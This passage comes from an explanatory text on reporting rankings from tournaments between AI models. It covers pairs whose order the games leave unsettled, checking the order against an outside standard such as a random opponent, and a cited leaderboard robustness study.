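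4. **The unsettled pairs.** List the pairs whose order the games don't establish, and say whether that means their order by total score or the winner of their match.
5. **A second standard.** Compare the order with at least one measure that doesn't come from the same games.

For the running example, a short statement might be: "Among six versions of one network, with 1,000 games per pair, #1 won the most games, followed by #2, #3, #4, #5 and #6. The gaps in total wins are all clear, but the match between #3 and #4 is too close to show which would win a longer match. Against a random player, #5 did better than #4."

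The second standard needs new evidence. Plomecka and colleagues recalculated their leaderboard using six other ways of combining the ten games. The ranking stayed similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.916 to 0.946 and at least four of the top five models unchanged. They also published skill profiles, which used 15 AI researchers' ratings of how much each game requires abilities such as planning or social reasoning. Both analyses are useful, but they reuse the results of the same games, so they can't reveal a weakness that no opponent in the pool exploited.

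If the two standards disagree about a pair, the researcher can score evaluators with and without that pair. In the running example, the standards disagree about #4 and #5, and five of the ten participants ranked those two in the opposite order from the tournament. Scoring the participants against the random-opponent order instead would raise their average displacement only from 4.0 to 4.2. But the two participants with perfect scores would lose them, and four of the other eight would score better.
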